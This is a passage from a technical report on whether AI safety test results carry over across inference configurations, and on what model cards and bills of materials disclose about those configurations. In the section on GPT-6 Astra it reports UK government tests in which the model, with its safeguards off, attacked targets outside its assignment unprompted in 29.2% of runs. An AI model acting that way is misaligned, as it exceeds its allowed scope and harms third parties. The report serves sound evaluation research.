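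$$\min(p_i, b_i) + \max(p_i - b_i,\, 0) = p_i.$$

Suppose the target model gives a compliance token a probability of 11.9% and the draft model proposes it 90% of the time. The engine accepts about 13% of these proposals, so the compliance token still comes up in 11.9% of replies. Typical acceptance, a looser form of this check, is faster but doesn't guarantee that the target model's probabilities are preserved. At temperature zero, both forms should accept little besides the target model's top choice.

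Kadadekar, an independent researcher, tested whether a real engine behaves this way. The tests used version 0.19 of vLLM, greedy decoding and three pairs of target and draft models from the Llama and Qwen families. Of the 953 prompts, 468 concern refusals, resistance to attacks, social bias and truthfulness, and the rest are controls for general ability. A core experiment produced 16,783 samples, and an expansion added 48,072.

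| Part of the expansion | Samples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Draft model trained to prefer harmful replies | 4,006 | Same bytes as with the normal draft |
| Draft model with weights rounded to 4 bits | 4,006 | Same bytes as with the normal draft |
| Two different random seeds | 24,036 | Same bytes with both seeds |
| bfloat16 instead of float16 | 12,018 | 36% to 53% of replies identical; safety rates moved by at most 2.7 points |
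| Target model with 70 billion weights | 4,006 | Refused 83.9% of 700 AdvBench requests; no run without the draft for comparison |

The strongest test used a harmful draft model that, run alone, refused only 2% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the normal draft model. When the target model checked the draft's proposals, replacing the normal draft model with the harmful one left all 4,006 replies byte-for-byte identical.

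The 100% match is between one draft and another. When Kadadekar compared speculative decoding with the target model running alone, 2,592 of 2,859 replies (90.66%) were identical. Kadadekar attributes the other 267 to rounding. Only 10 of them changed a safety label, about 0.7% of the 1,404 comparisons on safety prompts, so speculative decoding can't have changed the overall rate on those prompts by more than about 0.7 points.

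The screen's formal rules have three parts: a byte comparison, an equivalence test with a margin of 3 points, and a limit of 0.1 on Cohen's $h$. This last measure compares two rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, on a scale that gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}.$$

The largest $h$ for AdvBench refusals was 0.024, which corresponds to a fall from 79% to 78% in the bfloat16 runs. Across all safety tasks, the largest $h$ was 0.054.

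The equivalence tests are the weakest part of the paper. Kadadekar states that the core comparisons could reliably detect only differences of 7.4 to 8.3 points, which is hard to reconcile with a margin of 3 points. One bfloat16 comparison supposedly passed with an increase of 2.7 points, which leaves only 0.3 points for sampling error. Passing would take about 7,900 prompts even if both runs used the same prompts and every disagreement went in the same direction, but the bfloat16 experiment has only 4,006 samples per model pair across all tasks. The byte comparison is much more convincing and is enough to support most of the paper's conclusion.

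Kadadekar also chose the limit of 0.1 after seeing the data, but acknowledges this and advises others to use 0.2 until there is independent evidence. Simple text rules, not a language model or a person, labelled the replies in the expansion.

Even so, the paper is a good model for a claim about transfer because its limits are specific. Its claims don't cover temperatures above zero, engines other than vLLM, other model families, long conversations, agents, or methods where the draft proposes a branching tree of tokens. It excludes the 70-billion-weight run from the equivalence results because that run had no comparison. A reporting card lists both models, the acceptance method, temperature, engine version, hardware and test set, and the paper recommends repeating the screen when any of its stated boundaries changes. A deployer who samples at temperature 0.7 can therefore see that the result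 doesn't apply.

### Testing combinations

Developers may object that they can't test every configuration their customers might use. Four engines, three chat templates, five system prompts and six sampler settings already give $4 \times 3 \times 5 \times 6 = 360$ combinations.

A developer with an automated test could run all 360 configurations. With 300 requests each, they would need 108,000 replies, and Larsen's study of refusals alone used 70,080. But 2,030 prompts per configuration would require about 731,000 replies, and expert testing would be infeasible. Three number formats and two reasoning modes would raise the total to 2,160 configurations.

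Covering arrays are a standard way to reduce such numbers in software testing. A covering array is a list of test configurations that includes every combination of values for any chosen number of factors at least once. Pairwise coverage requires this for every two factors. For the grid of 360, that takes at least 30 runs, because there are 30 pairs of system prompt and sampler setting and each run contains only one. With a suitable arrangement of engines and templates, the same 30 runs cover all the other pairs. The reduction grows with the number of factors. *FairSense* (2025), a tool that simulates the long-term fairness of machine-learning systems, gives an example with ten two-valued parameters, where 12 of the 1,024 possible configurations cover every pair.

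A smaller case shows what pairwise coverage leaves out. With two engines, two templates and two system prompts, four of the eight configurations include every pair:

| Run | Engine | Template | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | vLLM | Developer's | None |
| B | vLLM | Edited | Bank's |
| C | llama.cpp | Developer's | Bank's |
| D | llama.cpp | Edited | None |

If the edited template causes unsafe replies only with the bank's system prompt, run B will reveal the fault. If the fault also requires llama.cpp, none of the four runs will reveal it. In the larger grid, 30 runs can cover at most 30 of the 120 combinations of engine, system prompt and sampler setting.

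The case for accepting this gap comes from studies of ordinary software. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors cause most failures, and nearly all failures involve no more than six. In a NASA application described in *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a single value was enough to trigger 67% of the failures, a combination of up to two values 93%, and a combination of up to three 98%. But according to the same guide, pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more, and is not enough for critical software. Covering every three-way combination in the grid of 360 would take at least 120 runs, and covering every four-way combination would take all 360.

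It is unclear whether these figures apply to language models. The software studies counted faults that appear when certain conditions occur together, but a failure rate can also rise gradually. If a new engine, a new template and a new system prompt each add 1 point to the failure rate, the three together could add 3 points without any unusual interaction. A pairwise design might never test all three changes together. But some faults in language model tests do fit the software pattern. RedSage-Bench's empty replies required both a particular stop string and a reasoning model, so pairwise coverage of those two factors would have exposed them.

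Temperature and top-p pose another difficulty because they are continuous. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains that testers have to divide continuous factors into a finite set of values. The array covers only those values, so a test at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8 would have missed most of the steep rise that Chen and colleagues found above 0.8 on WildJailbreak.

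Testers usually supplement a covering array with other methods, such as random tests, because the array can miss faults that depend on more factors than it covers, according to *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018). Random selection also supports a statistical claim. If 59 randomly chosen configurations all stay within a safety limit, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the configurations in the grid exceed it. In a grid of 360, up to 17 configurations could still exceed the limit, and a customer might be using one of them.

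### How wide should a safety claim be?

A safety claim can cover one exact configuration, a declared range, or all foreseeable uses. These need very different evidence.

| Scope | Evidence needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One exact configuration | A measured bound for $c_0$ | Few customers run that configuration, and the next engine update may end the claim |
| A declared range | A measured bound for every configuration in the range, or a transfer bound that covers the gaps | Someone has to check that each deployment stays inside the range |
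| All foreseeable uses | A transfer bound for any setting or system prompt that users may choose | No finite set of tests provides it |

Work on safety cases already treats scope as part of the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites a definition in which a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". It also describes the safety case as a document a developer maintains from the start of development until the system is retired.

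In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) write that a statement of scope should specify the system and the setting in which people will use it. It should also list the changes it already covers, the changes that require an updated safety case, and its remaining assumptions, such as a time limit or a safeguard's resistance to attacks.

The paper's example describes a model with a trillion parameters, its training, public access through an API, and an AI assistant that reports suspected misuse to staff. It omits the inference engine, chat template, system prompt and sampler settings. The example is only a sketch, and the paper's list leaves room for those details, but a developer who copied the example would leave the inference configuration undeclared.

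The same sketch offers a useful way to handle future changes. It argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause catastrophic harm, even if someone tries to use it that way, and adds a buffer for the gains expected from a year of better prompting and supporting software, and from a limited amount of further training. When developments exceed the buffer, the developer has to prepare a new safety case. In the terms used here, the buffer is an explicit allowance for $d$.

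Evidence that a model is unable to do something dangerous can carry over to untested configurations better than evidence that it refuses to. If the model lacks the necessary knowledge, no system prompt can elicit it. But testers first have to find the configuration in which the model performs best. A tester who used only greedy decoding on CyberMetric, for example, would have badly underestimated Primus-Merged. Once a model is capable enough to be dangerous, the argument from inability no longer works, and the safety claim has to rest on refusals and safeguards.

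For claims about refusals, a declared range of configurations is usually the best choice. A claim about one exact configuration is easy to defend but helps very few deployers, while a claim about all foreseeable uses goes further than tests can support. Developers have a commercial reason to widen the range, and Buhl and colleagues argue that society also benefits when a well-supported safety case covers more uses. They add that future systems may require narrower cases for particular applications. Narrowing the range can make it practical to test every combination, because fixing a factor divides the number of combinations by the number of values that factor could take.

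### A sample claim and its retest conditions

Suppose the bank fixes its engine and template but wants to choose among five system prompts and six sampler settings. That leaves 30 configurations, the same number as the pairwise design for the grid of 360, but now the bank can test every combination. It draws 300 requests at random from a pool of 5,000 harmful ones, sends them in each configuration with the output filter on, and finds no unsafe replies. It could then make this claim:

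> The assistant gives an unsafe reply to fewer than 2.2% of the harmful requests in our test pool, with 95% confidence for all 30 tested configurations together. The claim covers the checkpoint, engine version, start options and chat template identified in the attached record, with any of the five attached system prompts, any of the six listed sampler settings, and version 3 of the output filter on. We ran the tests on October 5, 2026, with 300 single-message requests in English per configuration. The claim does not cover longer conversations, uploaded documents, tool use or other languages. It expires after six months.

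The record would contain the full declaration, with a rendered request for each system prompt. The claim covers only the six listed sampler settings, so it doesn't cover a temperature of 0.5 even though the bank tested 0.4 and 0.6.

The bank also needs to decide in advance what it will do when something changes:

| Change | Required action |
|---|---|
| New weights, including fine-tuned or quantized versions | Retest all 30 configurations |
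| New engine version, number format or start options | Retest all 30 configurations |
| New template hash | Render all the test requests with both templates. If the text is identical, record the new hash; otherwise retest all 30 configurations |
| New or edited system prompt | Test it with all six sampler settings and recalculate the joint bound |
| New sampler setting | Test it with all five system prompts and recalculate the joint bound |
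| Output filter updated, relaxed or switched off | Retest all 30 configurations |
| New type of attack, or an incident in the live service | Suspend the claim, add relevant requests to the pool and retest |

A full retest takes only 9,000 replies, so repeating it after an engine update is simpler than arguing that the old result transfers. If the bank's evidence came from experts, the bank could first run a byte comparison or an equivalence test and ask the experts to return only if the results differed.

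Some changes happen without the deployer's knowledge, especially when another company hosts the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that quantization, engine bugs, template errors and changes by the provider can degrade a model in ways that overall scores may not reveal. It advises evaluators to compare a small set of results with published scores before a full test, and to investigate large differences. Buhl and colleagues recommend tracking a safeguard's actual success rate after deployment. The bank could do both by sending the live service 60 fresh requests from its test pool each day. If a hidden change raised the rate of unsafe replies to 5%, each day's test would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one unsafe reply.

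## What model cards and evaluation reports disclose

A deployer who wants to rely on a developer's safety result needs to know which configuration produced it. The largest counts of how often published results include their settings come from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study how people report AI evaluations. Its *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers*, a guide to the group's public database, reports that only about 3% of scores have complete documentation of their setup.

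### What the 3% measures

For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected 101,955 results for 5,816 models from leaderboards, evaluation software and direct contributions, and sorted them into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. They checked whether the record for each combination contained a temperature and a limit on reply length. Results for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, also needed the harness, a plan for the evaluation and its limits. At least one required value was missing from 48,698 combinations, and the other 1,763 (3.5%) counted as complete.

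This is a low bar, because a result can pass without reporting its inference engine, chat template, system prompt or top-p value. RedSage-Bench's score of 0.0% for Qwen3.6 would have passed, because its script set a temperature and a token limit, and the required values don't include the stop string that emptied every reply. At most 3.5% of these records could therefore contain the full minimum declaration described earlier, and the true share is probably much lower. The temperature was missing from 93.9% of the combinations and the token limit from 95.6%. No agent result passed, because none included the plan and the limits.

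The count covers only what the database contains, which may be less than the original documents contain. If a developer gives the temperature in a footnote and the person or program that copies the score leaves it out, it counts as missing. EvalEval's guide treats a missing detail as a claim that the developer deliberately didn't make. That seems too harsh, since Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that a value may be missing because nobody captured it.

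The same caution applies to the comparison between developers and outside evaluators. The database had results from both for 180 model-benchmark pairs. On average, the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of the basic required values, and the developers' records contained 0.0%. Developers may well disclose less, but an average of 0.0% suggests that their scores were also entered in a way that dropped the settings, such as by copying a table from an announcement.

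*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) describes the larger database that supplies these records, which held more than 200,000 results in May 2026. The platform that ran the model is missing or marked as unknown in 98% of its rows. That figure mostly reflects a few very large sources. When each of the database's 31 reporting formats counts equally, the platform appears in 27% of rows on average, and the temperature and the token limit each appear in 23%. Some formats therefore record settings fairly often, but they supply a small share of the results.

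In one of their own tests, Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation suite, and compared the score for each question with the official one. On a reasoning benchmark, the official replies from Pythia, an open model, were empty and scored zero. In the new run, the model produced text and earned low but non-zero scores. Batzner and colleagues attribute the difference to how the model was run, but they note that it isn't always possible to identify the exact cause from records that omit serving details such as the engine.

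### Why the share has since risen to 22%

On the EvalEval Coalition's website, *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* now reports that 78% of 134,652 results leave at least one setup item undisclosed, so 22% disclose every item checked. Both the test and the database have changed since the earlier figure, so the sixfold increase may not mean that disclosure has improved.

The EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* lists eight items in the current test: decoding, reasoning budget, output length, harness, harness version, context handling, test set and number of attempts. Some apply only to certain kinds of run. The test is stricter than before in requiring a harness and its version for every result. It is looser about the sampler, because a temperature, top-p or top-k value alone counts as disclosing the decoding settings. A report that gives only "top-p 0.95"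 passes that item without stating the temperature.

The database has also grown and now includes 311 benchmarks from aiXamine, where Deniz and colleagues used the same temperature and token limit for almost all their tests. If the database has a result for each of their 121 models on every benchmark, aiXamine accounts for about 37,600 results, more than the roughly 29,600 that pass in total. aiXamine alone could therefore explain most of the rise. This is a guess from the totals, but it is enough reason not to conclude that developers have become more open.

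The current test also skips the reasoning budget, instead of marking it as missing, if nothing in a record indicates whether the model used reasoning. A report that left out the reasoning mode could therefore pass, and so could one that stated only that reasoning was on, without the effort level or the token budget. This matters for safety results because Chen and colleagues found a very large difference in refusals between the same model with and without reasoning.

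EvalEval's database also gives a rough idea of how often the setup matters. It has 2,761 groups of results with scores for the same model, benchmark and metric under more than one setup. In 475 of them, or 17%, the scores differ by more than 5% of the metric's range. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since the 5% threshold ignores sampling error. More seriously, these groups make up only about 2% of the database. For nearly all the other results, the database doesn't show whether another setup would have changed the score.

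Outside checks are just as rare. In the June 2026 data, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. Of 181 groups of results from more than one organization, 94 had scores that differed by more than the 5% threshold.

### What developers' own documents contain

These counts describe leaderboards better than they describe system cards, because 92% of the results on EvalEval's site come from parties other than the model's developer. There is less evidence on developers' own documents, and most of it is qualitative.

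*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reports, as its main finding on reproducibility, that evaluation reports often omit the metric, the prompting strategy and the ability a benchmark is meant to measure. The team searched three research databases for work on evaluation and reporting, followed citations from recent surveys, and read the papers for recurring problems. They note that their survey is not a quantitative audit, and it gives no percentages.

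They also tried to compile a one-page summary for three models: OLMo 2 7B Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Base and Gemini Flash 2.0. Even for OLMo 2, which the Allen Institute for AI releases as part of a project on open research, the team often had to consult other papers and benchmark websites to find the metric. For safety, the institute reported a single average of 80.6 across six datasets, so readers couldn't tell whether the model did badly on one kind of risk and well on the others.

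The finished summary gives this average as a zero-shot result, meaning the prompt contained no worked examples, and marks the metric as not available. It doesn't list the engine, template, system prompt, temperature or token limit. OLMo 2 is an open model, so a deployer could rerun it on the six datasets. But if the new average were 70, the deployer couldn't tell whether its own configuration was less safe or its test had used different settings.

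Developers' safety conclusions can be even broader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 concludes in its summary that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". In the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from very low to low, explaining that recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

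Conclusions like these draw on many tests and on judgement, so no single temperature or system prompt could describe them, but they still need a stated scope. A company that uses Opus 5 with its own system prompt would want to know whether Anthropic's conclusion covers any system prompt or only the kinds Anthropic tested. Anthropic could state this in one sentence beside the conclusion and give the detailed settings with each test result.

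MLCommons, a consortium that develops tests for AI systems, took more care with settings in its *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark sent eight open models the same harmful requests in plain form and in forms designed to get around refusals. The share of unsafe replies was 11.08% for the plain forms and 18.65% for the others. Each comparison used the same generation settings for both forms, so a change of temperature can't explain the difference.

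MLCommons records the model identifiers, decoding settings, prompt templates, software versions and dates of the runs. The paper's section on generation settings lists these categories but not their values. The values would help readers work out why three of the five large models gave fewer unsafe replies to the disguised requests than to the plain ones. Maple and colleagues mention decoding effects as one possible explanation, along with errors by the automated judge, genuine robustness and failure to understand the disguised requests.

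The benchmark's rules exclude any model that helped create the test prompts, because those prompts might work unusually well against it. After the tests, the team discovered that it had used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate some prompts and had also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo, a hosting company's 8-bit version of the same model. The team had missed the overlap because the names differed. Maple and colleagues calculated that the affected prompts could not have changed the model's grade, and the next version of the benchmark will compare checkpoints instead of names.

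### Two test results for GPT-6 Astra

A score can be misleading without the setup that produced it. On September 3, 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar interactive environments that humans can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

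The Standard harness is the same for every provider, and the foundation treats its score as the one for comparing models. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing context, the text available to the model at each step. In a long task, the record of earlier steps can become too long to keep in full, so the software has to drop or summarize some of it. How it does this affects what the model can use to pick its next action.

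Both scores are accurate. Results from the Standard harness are suited to comparing Astra with a competitor's model, while the 99.9% shows how well Astra can perform with OpenAI's own tools. OpenAI's announcement that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3" fits only the 99.9%. If a table listed "GPT-6 Astra" with either number alone, readers would have to guess which setup produced it.

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure safety, but the same gap could occur in a test of dangerous abilities. A developer might argue that a model is safe because it can't complete a harmful task. If the developer tested it with a harness that managed context poorly, the result could understate the model's ability by as much as the 37 points seen here.

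The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, produced the other result. On September 28 it reported on tests of a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. According to The Next Web's article *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, the model attacked targets outside its assignment, unprompted, in 29.2% of runs. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was 6.3%. These were all simulated supply-chain attacks, which compromise software or services that the real target depends on.

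AISI measured the 29.2% rate on an earlier version of Astra, not the public one, and OpenAI's public service includes safeguards against advanced cyber requests. The public rate could be close to 29.2% or far below it, depending on how those safeguards work. A filter that checks only the user's request might miss this behaviour because the request was legitimate, but a classifier that checks the model's actions might stop most of the attacks.

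Switching off the classifiers was still sensible, because it let AISI measure what the model does when nothing blocks it. That is useful to know if the safeguards fail or if some customers get access with fewer of them. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol would mean little if Sol had run with its classifiers on.

EvalEval's current test covers the harness and, for agents, how the software handles context, so it would distinguish the two ARC-AGI-3 results. But none of its eight items concerns safeguards, so it would not reveal the difference between AISI's test and a test of the public service.

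### What reporting formats ask for

Model cards as Mitchell and colleagues originally proposed them could include the inference configuration, but the proposal didn't name it. Later formats are more specific about evaluation, but none of the four in the table covers all the main parts of the configuration.

| Format | Engine and version | Chat template and system prompt | Sampler settings | Reasoning effort | Safeguards |
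|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's template | Optional free-text field for software | No field | No field | No field | No field |
| EvalCards (2025) | No field | Prompting strategy only, such as zero-shot | No field | No field | No field |
| EvalEval's test, June 2026 | Harness only, for agents | Not required | Temperature and token limit | Not required | Not required |
| EvalEval's current test | Harness and its version, but no engine | Not required | Temperature, top-p or top-k, and a length limit | Checked only if the record shows that the run used reasoning, and a statement that it was on is enough | Not required |

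Hugging Face's template has an optional section for a model's effects on society, where developers can describe safety tests. It suggests questions such as whether the model is safe for children and what tests found about violence or privacy, but it doesn't ask for the settings used in those tests. The template also has a place for sample code for getting started with the model. That code may well include a temperature or a system prompt, but readers have no reason to assume that the safety tests used the same values.

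Dhar and colleagues kept EvalCards short, arguing that developers find long documents too much work and that many readers find them too technical. An EvalCard lists the types of input and output, the languages, and the ability and safety benchmarks with their metrics and prompting strategies. Everything else goes into optional footnotes. Dhar and colleagues want the card to appear wherever people get the model, including download pages and the dashboards of hosted services.

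A bank's manager may need only that short card, but an engineer deciding whether a result applies to the bank's own system needs the configuration. The card can serve both if it links each result to a separate record with the full settings. Reuel and colleagues similarly show the same record in two views. The technical view lists the missing fields and the differences between setups. The view for policymakers replaces the list with a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

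Their paper also compares 15 earlier reporting formats and tools, including STREAM, a standard for reporting evaluations. They classify STREAM as a partial reporting framework with no format for data from individual runs. A configuration record would belong in that data, because two runs of the same benchmark can use different settings.

The database format described by Batzner and colleagues already has fields for the hosting platform or inference engine, the prompt template, the temperature, top-p, the token limit and reasoning. EvalEval could add the engine and the template to its test without asking contributors to learn a new format. It would also need to require contributors to report the state of the safeguards, because that difference matters most in AISI's result.

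Extra fields help only if people fill them in. Reuel and colleagues point out that checklists duplicate work teams have already done for model cards, and that evaluators have rarely adopted such documents. Automatic conversion is more promising. Batzner and colleagues provide programs that convert logs from three widely used evaluation tools, HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect AI, into standard records. A developer who already uses one of these tools could publish a record of each safety test with little extra work.

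A converted log still lacks any setting that the harness never sent. Developers who run their own servers can fill in the defaults, but outside testers of a hosted model often can't, which is one reason the developer's record is valuable.

EvalEval makes missing information visible in the hope that developers will supply more. It does not grade a model as a whole or set a pass mark for it. Visible gaps may persuade a company whose competitors disclose more, but one more gap attracts little attention when 78% of results have them. Later sections cover machine-readable inventories and legal duties, which are other ways to get the information.

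### Trade secrets and help for attackers

Developers have two reasons to keep parts of a configuration private. Competitors could copy a system prompt that took months to write, and attackers could use details of a safeguard to get around it. For example, an attacker who knew the exact score at which a classifier blocks a reply could look for requests whose replies score just below it.

These concerns apply to only a few parts of the configuration. A competitor learns almost nothing from a temperature of 0.6, a limit of 8,192 tokens, the date of a test or the reasoning effort. For safeguards, readers mainly need to know which ones were on. AISI's report made clear that OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off, and readers could interpret the result correctly without knowing how the classifiers work.

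It is harder to decide whether to disclose the engine's version, because attackers could use it to identify servers with a known security flaw. A developer could delay publishing the version until it has upgraded its live service, or share it only with reviewers in the meantime. Developers that host their own models have more reason to do this than developers of open models, whose users choose their own engines.

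Some developers already publish their system prompts. Alibaba's default prompt for Qwen2.5 and Meta's safety prompt for Llama 2 are public, and xAI has promised to publish Grok's prompts. These cases count against the claim that system prompts must always stay secret, but they don't prove that publication is harmless. A prompt that identifies a model as a helpful assistant is also less valuable than one that runs a commercial product.

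For a developer who won't publish the prompt, an ordinary hash works well if the prompt is long, but a hash can reveal a short or predictable entry. Suppose a service has three filters with four levels of strictness each. There are only $4^3 = 64$ possible settings, so anyone could compute all 64 hashes and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string $r$ to the secret text $s$ before computing the hash:

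$$h = H(r \,\|\, s).$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and the two bars mean that one text follows the other. The developer publishes $h$ and shows $r$ and $s$ only to an auditor. If $r$ has 128 random bits, nobody can feasibly guess it.

If the developer uses a new random string for each test, two hashes of the same prompt will differ, so outsiders can no longer tell whether the prompt has changed. Using the same string for all tests of a product solves this, but an auditor who has the string could then try to guess later settings.

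A hash also can't show that the developer used the prompt in the test, so someone has to examine the logs. MLCommons, for example, restricts access to details of its automated judge, a group of language models that decides which replies are unsafe. Maple and colleagues publish the judge's stages, scoring rules and measured error rates. They let only authorized reviewers see the names of its models, the models' prompts and decoding settings, and the decision thresholds. They do this because developers could otherwise train a model to satisfy this judge without making the model safer.

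MLCommons has a better reason for secrecy than most developers have for hiding a system prompt, because publication could make its test less accurate. It also publishes its judge's error rates, so readers know how far to trust the judge even though nobody outside MLCommons can copy it. A developer with a secret system prompt could similarly publish safety results with and without the prompt, so that readers would know how much of the safety depends on it.

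Restricted review also has weaknesses, because someone has to choose the reviewers and readers have to trust that choice. MLCommons has made a modest start on such review, with one member organization examining the programs that produce the adversarial requests. Maple and colleagues argue that verification should rely on stored evidence and independent review, not only on a developer's word. They recommend securely storing the test configurations, dates, system identifiers, outputs and scoring records. The same records would let a reviewer check a developer's safety claim.

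A reasonable division for a hosted model would look like this:

| Entry | Publish | Show to authorized reviewers if publication is too risky |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Exact model identifier, and whether it is the released version | Hashes of the weight files |
| Software | Names of the engine and harness | Engine version and start options |
| Prompt | Template, and the system prompt or its hash | Full text of the system prompt and the rendered requests |
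| Sampler and reasoning | All values | Nothing |
| Date | Day and time of the run | Nothing |
| Safeguards | Which ones were on, and whether they match the public service | Thresholds, classifier prompts and detailed rules |

Developers seldom have a good reason to withhold any part of the inference configuration for an open model tested without safeguards. The weights and template are already public, and anyone who downloads the model can choose the remaining settings. Leaving those settings out of the model card protects very little, and every deployer who wants to check the result has to reconstruct them.

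## Configuration in CycloneDX, SPDX and G7 bills of materials

A bank that runs dozens of models needs records that a program can search and compare, which is hard to do with model cards. Software companies already exchange such records, called software bills of materials (SBOMs). An SBOM lists a product's components with their versions, suppliers and dependencies, so that a company can quickly find which of its products contain a library with a newly discovered flaw. A machine-learning bill of materials (ML-BOM) extends the list to models. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. If these formats had a field for each part of the inference configuration, developers could attach a full declaration to every safety result without inventing their own format.

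### The parts of a bill of materials

Version 1.7 of CycloneDX is also an international standard, Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025). The files are usually in JSON, a text format of names and values. Four kinds of entry hold most of the information.

| Entry | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component | One part of the product, such as a library, a file or a model | Type "machine-learning-model", name "Qwen/Qwen-7B" |
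| Property | A name and a value, for information that has no field of its own | Quantization: "BF16" |
| Hash | An algorithm and the fingerprint it produces | SHA-256 and 64 characters |
| Dependency | The other components that a component needs | The bank's assistant depends on vLLM and on the model |

A component can also have a package URL, a standard identifier that combines a package's name and version with where it is published. For a model on Hugging Face, the version is a repository commit, as in `pkg:huggingface/Qwen/Qwen-7B@ef3c5c9` (commit hash shortened here). A package URL with a commit is a good way to declare a checkpoint.

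Very little of this is compulsory. A component needs a type and a name, but its version, package URL and hashes are optional. A property needs only a name, its value can be any text, and the same name can appear several times with different values. A file could list the temperature as both 0.5 and 0.7, or as "warm", without breaking these rules. This flexibility makes sense in a format that also covers hardware, licences and cryptography, but it allows a file to follow the standard while declaring almost nothing.

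### The modelCard object

In CycloneDX, a component that represents a model should include a `modelCard` object, which has three parts. No other type of component may include one.

| Part of modelCard | Contents | Room for the inference configuration |
|---|---|---|
| `modelParameters` | Learning approach, task, architecture, datasets, formats of input and output | None, despite the name |
| `quantitativeAnalysis` | Metrics, each with a type, a value, a slice of the data and a confidence interval; graphics | None |
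| `considerations` | Users, use cases, technical limitations, performance tradeoffs, ethical risks, fairness, environmental impact | Free text only |

According to the documentation of SBoM, a programming library for the format, the object derives from Google's TensorFlow Model Card Toolkit, with some parts from another tool, VerifyML. CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, says the toolkit was one of the few examples to follow at the time. Google has since archived the toolkit. The object's origin is probably why its fields suit classifiers, which have no system prompt or temperature, better than chat models.

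In an example metric on CycloneDX's website, a text-to-speech model has a word error rate of 3.2% on the slice "General English", with an interval from 3.0% to 3.5%. A developer could enter a rate of unsafe replies in the same way, with the name of the test set as the slice. But the metric belongs to the model's component and has no field for settings, so it would attach the result to the checkpoint $w$ and leave out the configuration $c$.

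The March 2026 guide mentions temperature only in prose meant for human readers. Its example for Qwen-7B lists repetitive loops under greedy decoding as a technical limitation and sensitivity to sampler settings as a performance tradeoff. Its list of ethical risks recommends that deployers change the configuration for safety by telling the model in the prompt to prioritize safety, adding a filter called Qwen3Guard, and switching off reasoning when they need maximum safety. Some of this is plausible, since Chen and colleagues found far fewer unsafe replies with reasoning off. But modelCard has no dedicated field for recording any of these changes.

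### Templates, tokenizers and software stacks in the guide

The guide's most useful advice here is to list tokenizers and chat templates as separate components. A template listed as a component can have a version and a hash, which would distinguish the two different texts that are both called "Llama-2-Chat". The guide lists Qwen-7B's tokenizer file this way, with a package URL that includes a commit. It doesn't do the same for the chat template, and instead adds a single property to the model's component with the value "ChatML", which doesn't identify the exact template.

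A model repository can be listed as an assembly, a component that contains one component for each file. Quantized models in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, take less work to list because a single file contains the weights, default settings, tokenizer and template, so a hash of that file also covers the template.

The guide also mentions the generation_config file, but the values in its list of example properties come from config.json. They include Qwen-7B's 32 layers and vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, which the checkpoint already fixes, but not the temperature or top-p that the model's developer recommends.

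Another example shows how easily a commit can be left out. The example describes a version of Llama 3.2 3B from the company Unsloth and lists Meta's original as its ancestor, but the ancestor's package URL has no commit. The URL can therefore point to different files after an update, such as Meta's edit to a Llama 3.2 chat template.

The guide's software example is a stack used in training: a container image, Nvidia's CUDA libraries, PyTorch 2.10.0 and an H100 graphics card, with a graph of their dependencies. It has no equivalent example for a model in service, but the object that holds the training stack, called formulation, could also hold a serving stack. Ecma International defines formulation as covering how someone created, deployed or tested a component, and the guide suggests adding a workflow for testing. An evaluator could list vLLM, its version and its start options in formulation.

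Formulation also separates a declared formula, for people who want to reproduce a process, from an observed one, which describes what happened. This is close to the difference between a declared and an effective configuration, so an evaluator could put the planned settings in the declared formula and the values recovered from recorded requests in the observed one. The two formulas would have differed for most of Feng and colleagues' runs.

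### Registered names for AI properties

Any text can serve as a property name, so CycloneDX keeps a public register of agreed names. The *cdx:ai-ml Namespace Taxonomy* is the part for AI. The table compares its contents as of April 2026 with the parts of the inference configuration. The table omits the prefix `cdx:ai-ml:`, which all the names share.

| Part of the configuration | Registered name | What has no name |
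|---|---|---|
| Number format | `model:hyperparameter:quantization`, for the stored weights | The format used in calculation |
| Chat template | `tokenizer:hyperparameter:chat_template`, for the full text; `model:template:chat`, to mark a component as a template | The rendered request |
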